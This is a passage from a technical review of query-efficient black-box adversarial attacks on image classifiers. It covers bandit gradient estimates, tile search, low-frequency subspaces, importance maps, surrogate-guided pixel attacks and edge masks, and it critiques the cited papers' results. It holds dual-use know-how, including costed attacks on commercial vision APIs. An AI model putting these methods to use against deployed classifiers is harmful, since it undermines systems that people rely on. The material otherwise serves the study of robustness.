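Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Prior Convictions* on 5,000 ImageNet images. They averaged each gradient over tiles and measured the cosine between the averaged gradient and the original, which stayed fairly high even for large tiles. But if the correlation falls to 0.02 in tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, the cosine can't exceed 0.14 however many queries the attacker makes, although tiling still reduces the number of queries needed about 21-fold.

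### Reusing the gradient from one step to the next

Gradients also change little from one attack step to the next. When Ilyas and colleagues followed the path of an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES doesn't use this similarity, because it starts a new estimate at every step.

Their alternative comes from bandit optimisation, the study of choices whose payoff the player learns only by making them. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient, with one entry per tile, and repeats these steps:

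1. Draw a random pattern $u$ on the grid of tiles.
2. Enlarge the patterns to the size of the picture and query it at $x+\epsilon(v+\delta u)$ and $x+\epsilon(v-\delta u)$, where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small step sizes.
3. Multiply $u$ by the difference between the two losses and add a fraction of the result to $v$. This turns the guess towards $u$ if $u$ points uphill and away from it otherwise.
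4. Move the picture a small step along $v$ and clip it back inside the limit.

The signs in the published pseudocode would make $v$ point downhill, so anyone using it has to reverse one of them. To first order, $v$ cancels out of the difference in step 3, leaving $2\epsilon\delta\langle g,u\rangle$, which is what NES measures. The guess is therefore a running sum of one-direction NES estimates from successive images, much like momentum. Each step takes two queries, whereas NES used 100 per step in the $\ell_\infty$ tests.

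The table compares this attack with NES on Inception v3, using 10,000 images, again with a budget of 10,000 queries. The published averages count only successful attacks, so the last column also includes failures, counted as 10,000 queries each.

| Limit and attack | Failures | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$, NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
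| $\ell_\infty$, running guess | 11.6% | 1,781 | 2,730 |
| $\ell_\infty$, running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 1,530 |
| $\ell_2$, NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| $\ell_2$, running guess | 30.4% | 2,690 | 4,910 |
| $\ell_2$, running guess and tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 3,120 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the running guess without tiles took 1,214 queries on the images where NES succeeded. Its overall query count is higher than that of NES only because it also fooled the classifier on harder images. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the running guess helped only a little, and the tiles brought most of the improvement.

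Tiles help more on some networks than on others. On VGG16 under the $\ell_2$ limit, the full method failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues used the settings they had tuned for Inception v3. Retuning for VGG16 might have closed the gap, but a black-box attacker would need extra queries to do it.

### Splitting the tiles

The results suggest starting with large tiles, which take few queries, and moving to smaller ones when these stop helping. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) do this without estimating a gradient. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the best change according to the gradient moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$. Moon, An and Song checked white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most values did move by the full $\epsilon$, up or down,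 so the attacker only has to decide which values to raise and which to lower.

The search on ImageNet runs as follows:

1. Lower every input value by $\epsilon$ and divide each colour channel into 64 tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 192 tiles.
2. Take 64 of the tiles. For each one, query the picture with that tile raised to $+\epsilon$ and record how much the loss rises.
3. Measure the tile with the largest recorded gain again. If it still beats the next one on the list and its gain is positive, raise it for good. If another tile now has a larger recorded gain, put it back with its new value. Stop when the best gain is no longer positive.
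4. Go through the raised tiles in the same way to see whether lowering any of them again would help.
5. After all three batches, split every tile into four and repeat, starting from the current pattern.

The attack ends as soon as the label changes. Step 3 saves queries because the attacker doesn't measure every tile again after each change. If the loss is submodular, meaning that gains can only shrink as more tiles go up, an old measurement is an upper limit on the current gain, so skipping the new measurement is safe. Classifier losses aren't submodular. In Moon and colleagues' two-pixel example, raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if the first is down and 1.43 if the first is up. The search can overlook a tile whose gain has grown, but this does little harm in practice. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a plain greedy search reached about the same loss as a white-box attack.

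On Inception v3 with $\epsilon=0.05$, Moon and colleagues' tile search fooled the classifier on 98.5% of images with an average of 722 queries. When they ran the bandit attack with both improvements, it succeeded on 94.9% with an average of 1,030. The tile search's median was 237 queries, little more than one per starting tile, so about half of its successful attacks hardly got beyond the coarsest grid. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the gap in success rates was wider, with 81.3% for the tile search and 72.4% for the bandit attack.

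Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search succeeded on 48.0% of images, a 20-step white-box attack on 47.2% and the bandit attack on 38.6%. The white-box attack used the gradient and took far fewer steps, but in this case its success rate was no higher than the search's.

Targeted attacks on ImageNet suggest that tiles alone do not explain the tile search's success. With a budget of 100,000 queries, the tile search succeeded on 99.9% of images and took 7,485 queries on average. The bandit attack also uses tiles, but it succeeded on 92.3% and took 26,421 queries, which is worse than NES, with 99.7% and 16,284. Moon and colleagues tuned two of the bandit attack's settings for this test, but it has several others. Their own search has only one setting, the starting tile size.

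### Sharp edges or smooth ones

Tiles change abruptly at their borders. An attack can instead choose values on a coarse grid and interpolate between them, as QEBA did with enlarged images. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) compared tiles with interpolation within one label-only attack, DACES. DACES draws a population of 23 candidate changes from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by their length and by whether they fool the classifier, and refits the distribution to the best ones. It uses a diagonal covariance matrix because a full one for an ImageNet picture would have over 22 billion entries.

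Duwe and colleagues looked at four ways to reduce the number of dimensions. Two restrict which pixels the attack may change. They left these out of the main comparison because none of the competing attacks works with that restriction. The other two enlarge a coarse pattern. One copies each value to the nearest pixels, which makes tiles, and the other uses bilinear interpolation, which makes smooth transitions.

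Tiles did better than interpolation on all seven ImageNet networks, including three adversarially trained ones. The score adds up the length of the change over all 30,000 queries, so lower is better, and the tiles' average was 15% lower. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharp edges, however, because the example patterns in the paper have 768 values for the tiles and 588 for the interpolation.

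The choice of network affects the results more than the choice of subspace does. DACES with tiles had the lowest, and so best, average score of the attacks tested on ImageNet, 21% below HopSkipJumpAttack's. But its score was twice CGBA's on a vision transformer and less than a third of CGBA's on ResNet-50. CIFAR-100 images are small enough to attack directly, and DACES used no coarse grid on them. There, HopSkipJumpAttack's score on ResNet-50 was a quarter of DACES's. Much of the advantage of DACES on ImageNet may therefore come from the coarse grid, but Duwe and colleagues didn't test HopSkipJumpAttack on the same grid.

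### Low frequencies

A different way to make neighbouring pixels move together is to build changes from smooth waves. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes a row of $N$ pixels as a sum of $N$ cosine waves. The coefficient of wave $k$ is

$$c_k=a_k\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}x_i\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2i+1)}{2N}\right),$$

where $a_k$ is a scaling factor that makes the transform preserve lengths. Wave 0 is constant, and higher waves change faster from pixel to pixel. For two neighbouring pixels, the waves are the same directions that principal component analysis finds, but they need no data. For a picture, the attacker applies the transform to the rows and then to the columns.

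SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues published in 2019, tests such directions one at a time. The attacker picks a direction at random from a set of mutually perpendicular directions, adds a small multiple of it to the picture and queries the result. If the score of the correct class falls, they keep the change. If not, they try subtracting it. Each direction therefore takes at most two queries. Because the directions are perpendicular, $T$ accepted changes of length $\rho$ combine into a change of length $\rho\sqrt T$. With $\rho=0.2$, for example, the attacker can make 625 changes before reaching an $\ell_2$ limit of 5. In SimBA-DCT, the directions are cosine patterns.

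*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) presents a related method, PPBA, as an application of compressed sensing. While ZORO assumes that the gradient is sparse, PPBA assumes that some successful change to the picture is sparse in frequency, with its weight on the lowest frequencies. The attacker keeps the $m$ lowest-frequency cosine patterns, writes them as the rows of a matrix $A$, and looks for a vector $z$ of $m$ numbers such that the picture $x+A^\top z$ fools the classifier.

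This method uses little of compressed sensing. The attacker doesn't take random measurements of an unknown sparse vector or run a recovery algorithm such as CoSaMP. Li, Ji and colleagues say that their matrix has the restricted isometry property because its rows are orthogonal, but it maps every vector made only of high frequencies to zero, however sparse the vector is. The method is best judged as an attack restricted to a subspace of dimension $m$. They set $m$ to 1,500 for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3, all below 2% of $d$.

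The search within the subspace works like this:

1. Start with $z=0$. For each of its $m$ entries, keep a tally of how often lowering it by $\rho$, leaving it alone or raising it by $\rho$ was part of a successful step.
2. For every entry, draw one of the three moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their success rates so far.
3. Query the picture with all these moves made at once. If the gap between the correct class and the best other class shrinks, keep the new $z$.
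4. Update the tallies of all entries and repeat.

Each tally starts with one success and one failure per move, so the three moves are equally likely at first. If an entry goes up in a successful step, the estimated success rate for "up" becomes 2/3, the others stay at 1/2, and the probability of going up again is 40%. If the step had failed, that probability would be 25%. Each query gives only a yes or no for about 1,000 simultaneous changes, so it provides very weak evidence about any single entry.

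The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet images with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and a budget of 2,000 queries. The query averages count each failure as 2,000 queries. The version with fixed probabilities draws all three moves with equal probability throughout.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 52.0%, 1,521 queries | 26.1%, 1,777 queries |
| Bandits with running guess and tiles | 74.7%, 970 | 55.9%, 1,274 |
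| SimBA-DCT | 87.0%, 779 | 61.2%, 1,181 |
| PPBA with fixed probabilities | 82.9%, 790 | 62.1%, 1,118 |
| PPBA | 84.8%, 668 | 65.3%, 1,051 |

Most of the gain over NES comes from searching low frequencies. SimBA tests one pattern at a time, while PPBA with fixed probabilities changes about two thirds of the patterns at once, yet they perform about equally well. Learning the probabilities from past steps then saves about 15% of the queries on ResNet-50 and 6% on Inception v3.

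Li, Ji and colleagues also tested the subspace separately from the search. Confining NES to low frequencies raised its success rate on ResNet-50 from 52.0% to 79.2%. A random subspace gave no improvement (50.7%), as the subspace rule predicts. Adding tiles to the bandit attack with the running guess raised its success on ResNet-50 from 54.1% to 74.7%, and adding low frequencies instead raised it to 78.3%. On VGG-16 and Inception v3, the two success rates were within a percentage point of each other. Tiles and low frequencies seem to exploit the same property of the gradient, and the choice between them hardly matters.

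With a white-box attack, the paper found that changes confined to the low frequencies were only about half as long as unconfined ones. This is weak evidence that low frequencies contain the best changes, because the unconfined attack could have found the same changes and so stopped far from the optimum. The averages in the table also leave out the queries used to choose $m$, which involved attacking 100 extra images with different values and can take up to 200,000 queries for each value tried.

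Li, Ji and colleagues also tested PPBA on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. They tried to remove the service's top three labels for each of 50 pictures, changing each input value by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. They succeeded on 84% of the pictures, and the successful attacks took 314 queries on average. At the price they quote, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that is about 47 cents per successful attack.

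### The largest components of the picture itself

The low frequencies are the same for every picture, but an attacker can also choose components that are strong in the picture under attack. In a sparse-domain attack, the attacker transforms the picture, ranks its coefficients by magnitude and changes only the $k$ largest. The ranking takes no queries. The wavelet attack of Cai, Lou and colleagues did better when it left out the small coefficients.

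The approach works only if the classifier is most sensitive to the components with the largest coefficients in the picture, which is not guaranteed. For example, the score of a linear classifier has the same gradient for every picture, regardless of which of the picture's coefficients are largest.

*A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks* directly tests this idea on radio signals rather than images. Its attack changes only the sample points where the signal has the largest amplitude. On average, 35% of the top 2% of points by amplitude were also among the 2% that a white-box attack changed most, compared with 2% expected by chance.

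The attack became only slightly more efficient, much less than such a strong overlap would suggest. The attacker used HopSkipJumpAttack's method with random probes at the strong points only, and counted a success when 30% of the detected signals disappeared. The success rate was 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for probes at every point. The paper reports this as an increase of 2.5%, which is the relative increase and equals 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 test signals per method, a gap of that size would be well within the range of chance. Random noise of the same strength succeeded on 36.6% and 40.8% of signals respectively, so much of the effect does not depend on the search. Probing only the strong points reduced the average energy of the change from 5.18% to 5.00% of the signal's.

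LSDAT, from Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Rank and Sparse Decomposition for Low-Query Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, splits the picture in a different way. It treats the picture as a matrix $X$ and writes it as $L+S$, where $L$ is a simple background and $S$ contains the edges and details. The split minimises

$$\|L\|_*+\lambda\|S\|_1 ,$$

where $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which is small for matrices with repetitive rows, and $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes in $S$, which favours sparsity.

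The attacker also splits a second picture that has a different label. They keep the background of the first picture and blend its details step by step into those of the second, trimming the change to the permitted size and querying the label after each step. If the label hasn't changed after a few steps, they replace the second picture, trying up to 100 in total. Every query tests a point on a line fixed beforehand, so the attacker uses no queries to estimate a gradient. But they need other pictures with known labels, which tiles and cosine patterns don't require.

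LSDAT used 29% fewer queries on ResNet-50 than Bayes Attack, an earlier method that searches low frequencies, when its second pictures were chosen at random. It used 48% fewer when they came from a list of pictures that had worked before. Esmaeili and colleagues also report higher success rates in both cases.

They argue that the difference between the two sets of details is probably the sparse direction closest to the shortest path across the boundary. They assume that the classifier is locally linear and look for a change that is sparse, points towards the second picture and ends up near it. The sparse part of the difference between the two pictures fits that description. Whether the classifier responds to it has to be tested by experiment.

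The experiments suggest that the structure of the picture under attack doesn't matter very much. With a list of successful second pictures and an $\ell_2$ limit of 20, LSDAT succeeded on 384 of 500 images. A single second picture, showing keys on a black background, accounted for 47% of these successes and took 3.3 queries on average, so the details of one picture fooled the classifier on many others. A limit of 20 is five times the typical one, so many of these changes may be clearly visible.

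### Choosing a starting direction from the spectrum

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, tested whether classifiers are most sensitive to the frequencies in which pictures vary most. They divided 1,000 ImageNet pictures into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and added noise of a fixed size to one cosine frequency at a time, in one of three channels (brightness and two colour differences). They compared how much the loss rose with how much that frequency varies across the blocks of unaltered pictures.

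For a vision transformer, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.93 in the three channels. For ResNet-50 it was above 0.91 in two channels but only 0.03 in the third, which appears to be brightness. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong for both networks. But they find that all the networks they tested are far more sensitive to brightness than to colour, so for ResNet-50 the rule seems to fail in the most important channel. On an adversarially trained network, the correlation was about 0.7 for brightness and −0.41 for one colour channel.

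They use the rule to choose a starting direction for a label-only attack under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The attacker draws random noise for each frequency, with more noise at frequencies where the picture varies more, converts it back to pixels and keeps only the signs. Choosing this direction needs no queries. The attacker then measures how far to go in that direction before the label changes, flips the signs of groups of pixels and keeps the flips that shorten the distance. The groups follow the patches of equal sign in the starting direction, so a flip doesn't cut through them.

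Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that the starting direction agrees with the signs of the gradient better than chance on average. This can't be true of the procedure as they describe it. The noise is equally likely to come out with all its signs reversed, so its average agreement with any fixed gradient is zero. Better-chosen frequencies can make the agreement larger in size, whether positive or negative, and an attacker could then try both the direction and its opposite.

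The measured distances on ResNet-50 are more informative. They are in the units of the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which is usually about 0.05.

| Starting direction | Average distance | Median distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise every value equally | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| Towards a picture of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| Gaussian noise, independent for each value | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Randomly coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
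| Runs of neighbouring values with alternating signs | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Noise weighted by the picture's frequencies | 0.078 | 0.069 |

The weighted noise cuts the median distance to a fifth of that for independent noise before the search begins. But the alternating runs, which use no information about the picture, do almost as well at the median. Most of the reduction on this network comes from moving neighbouring values together, and the picture's spectrum adds little. However, Liu and colleagues report that replacing the weighted noise with other starting directions severely lowers the full attack's success rate. Knowing more about the classifier wouldn't help much, because when they put the noise on a network's most sensitive frequencies instead, the gain was marginal on that network and the attack did much worse on other networks.

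## Where can an importance map come from when the gradient is hidden?

Tiles and low frequencies limit which patterns an attacker tries, but the attacker still has to choose where in the picture to try them. An importance map gives every pixel or region a score that estimates how much it affects the classifier's output, and the attacker starts with the highest-scoring ones. White-box attackers compute the map from the network's weights. A black-box attacker has to estimate it by querying the classifier, compute it from another network or derive it from the picture itself.

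### The white-box original

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that tries to change as few input values as possible. Let $F_j(x)$ be the network's output for class $j$, and let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$, with a row for each class and a column for each input value. JSMA turns each column into one score:

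$$S_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Bigl|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Bigr| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An input value gets a positive score only if raising it increases the model's output for class $t$ and decreases its total output for the other classes. The attacker raises the values with the highest scores, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. To lower values instead, the attacker reverses both inequalities.

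*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains that these conditions are very strict for single values, so JSMA scores pairs, adding the derivatives of the two values before applying the formula. Suppose raising value $p$ adds 3 to the target class and 1 to the others, while raising $q$ adds 1 to the target and subtracts 4 from the others. Alone, $p$ scores 0 and $q$ scores 4, but together they score $4\times3=12$.

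The formula is simpler if $F$ stands for the network's probabilities. They always add up to 1, so the other classes together lose exactly what class $t$ gains, and the score is the square of the derivative of the target's probability. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the original attack used logits. Logits have no fixed total, so the sum over the other classes adds information that the target's derivative doesn't give.

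On MNIST, JSMA succeeded in 97.1% of attempts to turn a digit into a chosen class. It changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per image. It scales poorly because it searches over pairs of input values. A digit has about 307,000 pairs, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 11 billion. *FastJSMA* (2025) replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, one for suppressing classes and one for promoting them. It took 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and also ran on ImageNet, where JSMA ran out of memory.

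A black-box attacker who sees all the class scores could build the same map by finite differences. Each query returns every score, so estimating the whole Jacobian takes no more queries than estimating one gradient, or 785 for a digit image. If the attack rebuilds the map each round and changes two values per round, changing 32 values takes 16 rounds and about 12,600 queries. For the larger colour image, a single map takes 150,529 queries.

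Computing the map only once, on the clean image, would save most of the rounds, but the map can become inaccurate as the image changes. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network with two inputs to compute the logical AND. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is large only in a narrow band around this jump, so a map computed outside that band would show the second input as unimportant.

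### Covering one block at a time

The simplest way to measure a map on the target is to cover part of the picture, for example with a grey square, and see how far the score of the correct class falls. If $f$ is that score and $x^{(b)}$ is the picture with block $b$ covered, the importance of the block is

$$I_b=f(x)-f(x^{(b)}).$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $14\times14=196$ blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The attacker makes one query with each block covered and one with the picture uncovered, 197 in total. Halving the side of the blocks roughly quadruples the number of queries.

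Covering one block at a time can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 0.9 if at least one of the dog's eyes is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9, so both eyes get an importance of zero. Yet an attacker who disrupted both would succeed.

Methods that cover many blocks at once can detect such combinations. RISE, which was designed to explain a classifier's answers, covers random parts of the picture in each query and rates each spot by the classifier's average score over the masks that left it visible. With half of the blocks covered at random, the dog's score averages 0.9 when the left eye is visible and 0.5 when it isn't, so the eye now stands out.

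The drawback is random error, because the other blocks also change from mask to mask. If the blocks' effects add up, the error in each block's estimate after $N$ masks is about $\sqrt{196/N}$ times the size of a typical effect. The error is therefore about as large as a typical effect with 196 masks, and about a third as large with 1,764.

Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out credit, also handle the two eyes. The method starts with the picture fully covered, uncovers the blocks one by one in a random order, and credits each block with the rise in the score when it appears. A block's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The left eye appears before the right in half of the orders and gets 0.8, and it gets nothing in the other half, so its value is 0.4. An exact calculation for 196 blocks would need the score of every combination of covered and uncovered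 blocks, about $10^{59}$ queries. In practice one averages over a few random orders. Each order takes 195 queries, plus two queries shared by all orders for the fully covered and fully visible pictures.

| Side of a block | Blocks | Cover each block once | Random masks, error a third of a typical effect | Shapley values from 10 random orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 pixels | 49 | 50 | 441 | 482 |
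| 16 pixels | 196 | 197 | 1,764 | 1,952 |
| 8 pixels | 784 | 785 | 7,056 | 7,832 |
| 1 pixel | 50,176 | 50,177 | 451,584 | 501,752 |

A useful map takes at least 197 queries, which is a lot compared with a good untargeted attack. The tile search by Moon and colleagues took a median of 237 queries on Inception v3, and most of those queries tested changes that the attacker could keep. An attacker who covers blocks learns where the classifier is sensitive, but not whether to raise or lower the values there. A grey square is also a much larger change than an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, so the map may highlight the wrong places. A map makes more sense before a long attack. Moon and colleagues' targeted attacks averaged 7,485 queries, so a 197-query map would add less than 3%.

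An attacker who sees only labels gets very little from covering, since the label usually survives the loss of one block.

Some explanation methods need gradients instead of masks, and an attacker can also estimate the gradients from queries. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) does this and tests the maps in transfer attacks, which attack the target with images made to fool a surrogate model. The maps raised success rates by 1.4% on average, but estimating gradients takes many queries.

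### Borrowing the order from a surrogate

A surrogate model provides a map without any queries to the target. Unlike principal components of reference gradients, which describe pictures in general, the map belongs to the picture under attack. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, use the surrogate only to decide the order in which to work through the pixels, and decide everything else by querying the target. The attack runs as follows:

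1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean image. Add up the magnitudes over the three colour channels at each pixel, and sort the pixels from largest to smallest.
2. Take the next pixel in the list. Each channel can go up or down by $\epsilon$, which makes eight combinations. Query the target with all eight.
3. Keep the best one if it lowers the gap between the correct class and the best other class. Otherwise leave the pixel alone.
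4. Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out.

The attack uses eight queries on every pixel, whether or not the pixel matters. A full pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on an ImageNet image. The tests allowed 20,000 queries, enough for 2,500 pixels or 5% of an ImageNet image, so the order in which the attack visits pixels determines which 5% it tries.

The table shows results on 1,000 images per dataset. All the target models had ordinary training. The surrogates were adversarially trained networks with different architectures, a PreActResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ConvNeXt for ImageNet.

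| Target | Success with $\epsilon=4/255$ | Queries | Success without this limit | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1,997 | 100% | 318 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 84.7% | 6,662 | 99.9% | 477 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.0% | 13,152 | 99.9% | 980 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 37.8% | 16,096 | 100% | 1,620 |

The paper's figures for ResNet-50 at larger budgets are consistent only if the averages count each failed attack as using the full budget. If so, the successful attacks on ResNet-50 with $\epsilon=4/255$ took about 8,600 queries on average, or about 1,070 pixels.

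The comparisons in Wang and colleagues' paper don't establish their claim that GreedyPixel is the strongest black-box attack to date. The rivals under the $\epsilon=4/255$ limit were mostly transfer attacks and combinations of transfer with queries, and the best of them on ResNet-50 succeeded on 42.2% of images. Neither Square Attack nor Moon and colleagues' tile search was included. Without the limit, the rival was BruSLe, which could change at most 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture and succeeded on 98.0% of images on ResNet-50 with 913 queries on average. GreedyPixel's average of 980 queries corresponds to about 120 pixels tried, so it probably won by changing more pixels.

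The theoretical argument for the surrogate's order also has a gap. Wang and colleagues argue that it beats a random order as long as the two networks' gradients point in similar directions at each pixel, as measured by the cosine. But the order depends on the sizes of the gradients, not their directions. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a size of 3 at pixel A and 1 at pixel B, while the target's has 1 at A and 3 at B. Even if the directions agree perfectly at both pixels, the surrogate puts A first when B should come first. Conversely, reversing every sign in the surrogate's gradient wouldn't affect the attack, because the attack tries all eight sign combinations anyway.

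The paper's other argument for a fixed list is that it avoids visiting the same pixel twice. Random draws with replacement would take over 570,000 draws, on average, to reach every pixel of an ImageNet picture, compared with 50,176 from a list. But only about 60 of the 2,500 draws that the budget allows would be repeats, and a random list without repeats would do just as well.

If the surrogate and the target disagree, the attacker wastes queries, but the target's loss never gets worse because the attacker discards any change that doesn't help. On ResNet-50, the surrogate's order gave a success rate of 60.0%, against 54.9% for a random order and 86.1% for an order taken from the target's own gradient. The surrogate therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement over random order that the target's gradient gave.

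On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues let the attack change only the top 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels, ranked by importance. With the surrogate's ranking, the attack succeeded on 29.9%, 86.1% and 97.6% of images, compared with 50.3%, 90.3% and 98.6% when the ranking came from the target's own gradients. The two rankings worked about equally well at 30% and 50%, but the surrogate's was much less accurate for the most important pixels.

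Recomputing the surrogate's map after every 100 pixels and starting again from the top of the new map lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 40.0%. Doing the same with the target's own gradients lowered it only to 97.4%. The surrogate's highest-ranked pixels probably changed little, so the attack kept using queries on pixels it had already dealt with.

The choice of surrogate may explain some of the mismatch. Wang and colleagues prefer adversarially trained networks because their gradients emphasise edges and textures, where changes are also harder to see. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that gradients of ordinary classifiers tend to be larger in flat regions. The targets here were ordinary classifiers, so an ordinary surrogate might have given a better order. Wang and colleagues say that adversarially trained surrogates did better than ordinary ones, but by their description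 they used a random order in place of the ordinary surrogates, so they apparently never tested any.

The GreedyPixel paper also reports tests on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition with 400 queries per image, enough for 50 pixels. In the examples shown, confidence in the correct class fell, sometimes to zero. The paper doesn't give a success rate for these tests.

### Steering a random search

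A surrogate's map can also guide a random search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known random-search attack. Each proposal changes a square at a random position and keeps the total change close to the permitted limit. On ImageNet, its untargeted attacks used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's sign-based attack.

*PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two attacks that use a surrogate. The first, SGSA, directs these squares with saliency maps computed on the surrogate at several scales. The second, TGEA, evolves a population of adversarial changes against the surrogate, then uses it as the starting population for an evolutionary search on the target. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both attacks used 30 to 60% fewer queries than versions without a surrogate. SGSA was more efficient, while TGEA succeeded more often.

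A 30 to 60% reduction cuts the number of queries by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Square Attack averaged only 197 queries per picture in Yuan and He's comparison, so it would need 60 to 120 fewer. That matters to an attacker limited to 200 queries, but hardly to one allowed 10,000.

The surrogate's map saves queries only if squares drawn from it improve the loss more often than squares drawn uniformly. Suppose that 5% of the possible squares improve the loss and that 20% of draws from the map land on them. An attacker who draws half of the squares from the map and half uniformly then finds an improvement in 12.5% of queries, 2.5 times as often as with uniform draws alone. If the map gives the useful squares no weight, the uniform half still finds an improvement in 2.5% of queries. A bad surrogate therefore at most doubles the number of queries, whereas an attacker who used only the map could miss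 the useful squares altogether.

### Finding the object

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) object in *Saliency Attack* that a surrogate needs training data similar to the target's, which the attacker may not have, and that the usefulness of its importance map depends on how similar the two networks are. They instead use a network for salient object detection, which marks the object that stands out in a picture, regardless of any classifier's output. The network scores each pixel between 0 and 1. Pixels that score at least 0.1 form a mask, and the attacker changes only pixels inside it.

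Finding the mask takes no queries. Inside it, the attacker searches for blocks to change by $\pm\epsilon$:

1. Resize the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and divide it into blocks of 16 by 16. Keep only the parts inside the mask.
2. Query the target with each block raised by $\epsilon$ and with each block lowered by $\epsilon$, and sort the blocks by their effect on the loss.
3. Take the best block, if it improves on the best loss so far, and split it into smaller ones. Reverse the sign of the change in each smaller block and keep the best. Repeat until the blocks are single pixels or no smaller block helps.
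4. Go back up one level and do the same with the second-best block, and so on.
5. If the label still hasn't changed, start again with initial blocks half the size.

Without a mask, the second step would take 512 queries. If the object fills a third of the picture, it takes about 170.

The mask makes the classifier harder to fool, though. If the mask contains half of the gradient's summed magnitude, an attacker under an $\ell_\infty$ limit needs twice the $\epsilon$ for the same predicted rise in the loss. Dai and colleagues accept this because they want changes that people won't notice. When they added the mask to Square Attack and to Moon and colleagues' tile search, the changes became much less visible and the success rates fell only a little.

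The evidence that the mask marks influential pixels is mostly visual. Dai and colleagues show pictures in which the pixels with large gradients roughly coincide with the main object. That can't hold for every classifier, because the object detector produces the same mask whichever classifier is attacked. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, the mask excludes pixels that matter. The attacker can't correct this mistake through queries because it never tries pixels outside the mask. GreedyPixel can still reach a pixel low on its list if the query budget lasts.

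Dai and colleagues believe they were the first to confine black-box changes to a salient region, but regional masks are older. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2019) used them, together with low frequencies and surrogate gradients, to steer the random proposals of a label-only attack. The combination did much better than earlier label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

### Keeping the edges

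Edges are even easier to find than objects, since a simple filter is enough. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) describes the Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA), which uses edges to mark the pixels to leave alone. Like QEBA, TEA uses only labels and moves a picture $x_t$ of the class the attacker wants towards another picture $x_s$. The idea is that the classifier relies heavily on edges to recognise $x_t$, so the attacker should change the smooth areas first.

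The attacker makes the edge map from $x_t$ with Sobel filters, which measure how quickly the brightness changes horizontally and vertically. They keep the pixels where the change lies between two thresholds and blur the result. This gives a mask $M$ with values near 1 at edges and near 0 in smooth areas. The first stage moves the whole picture at once:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,(x_s-x_k)\odot(1-M),$$

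where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker makes one query after each step, lengthens the next step by 10% if the label has survived, and ends the stage when it hasn't. In the example that Swaminathan and Akgün show, a bee-eater moves about 20% closer to a spoonbill in 15 queries.

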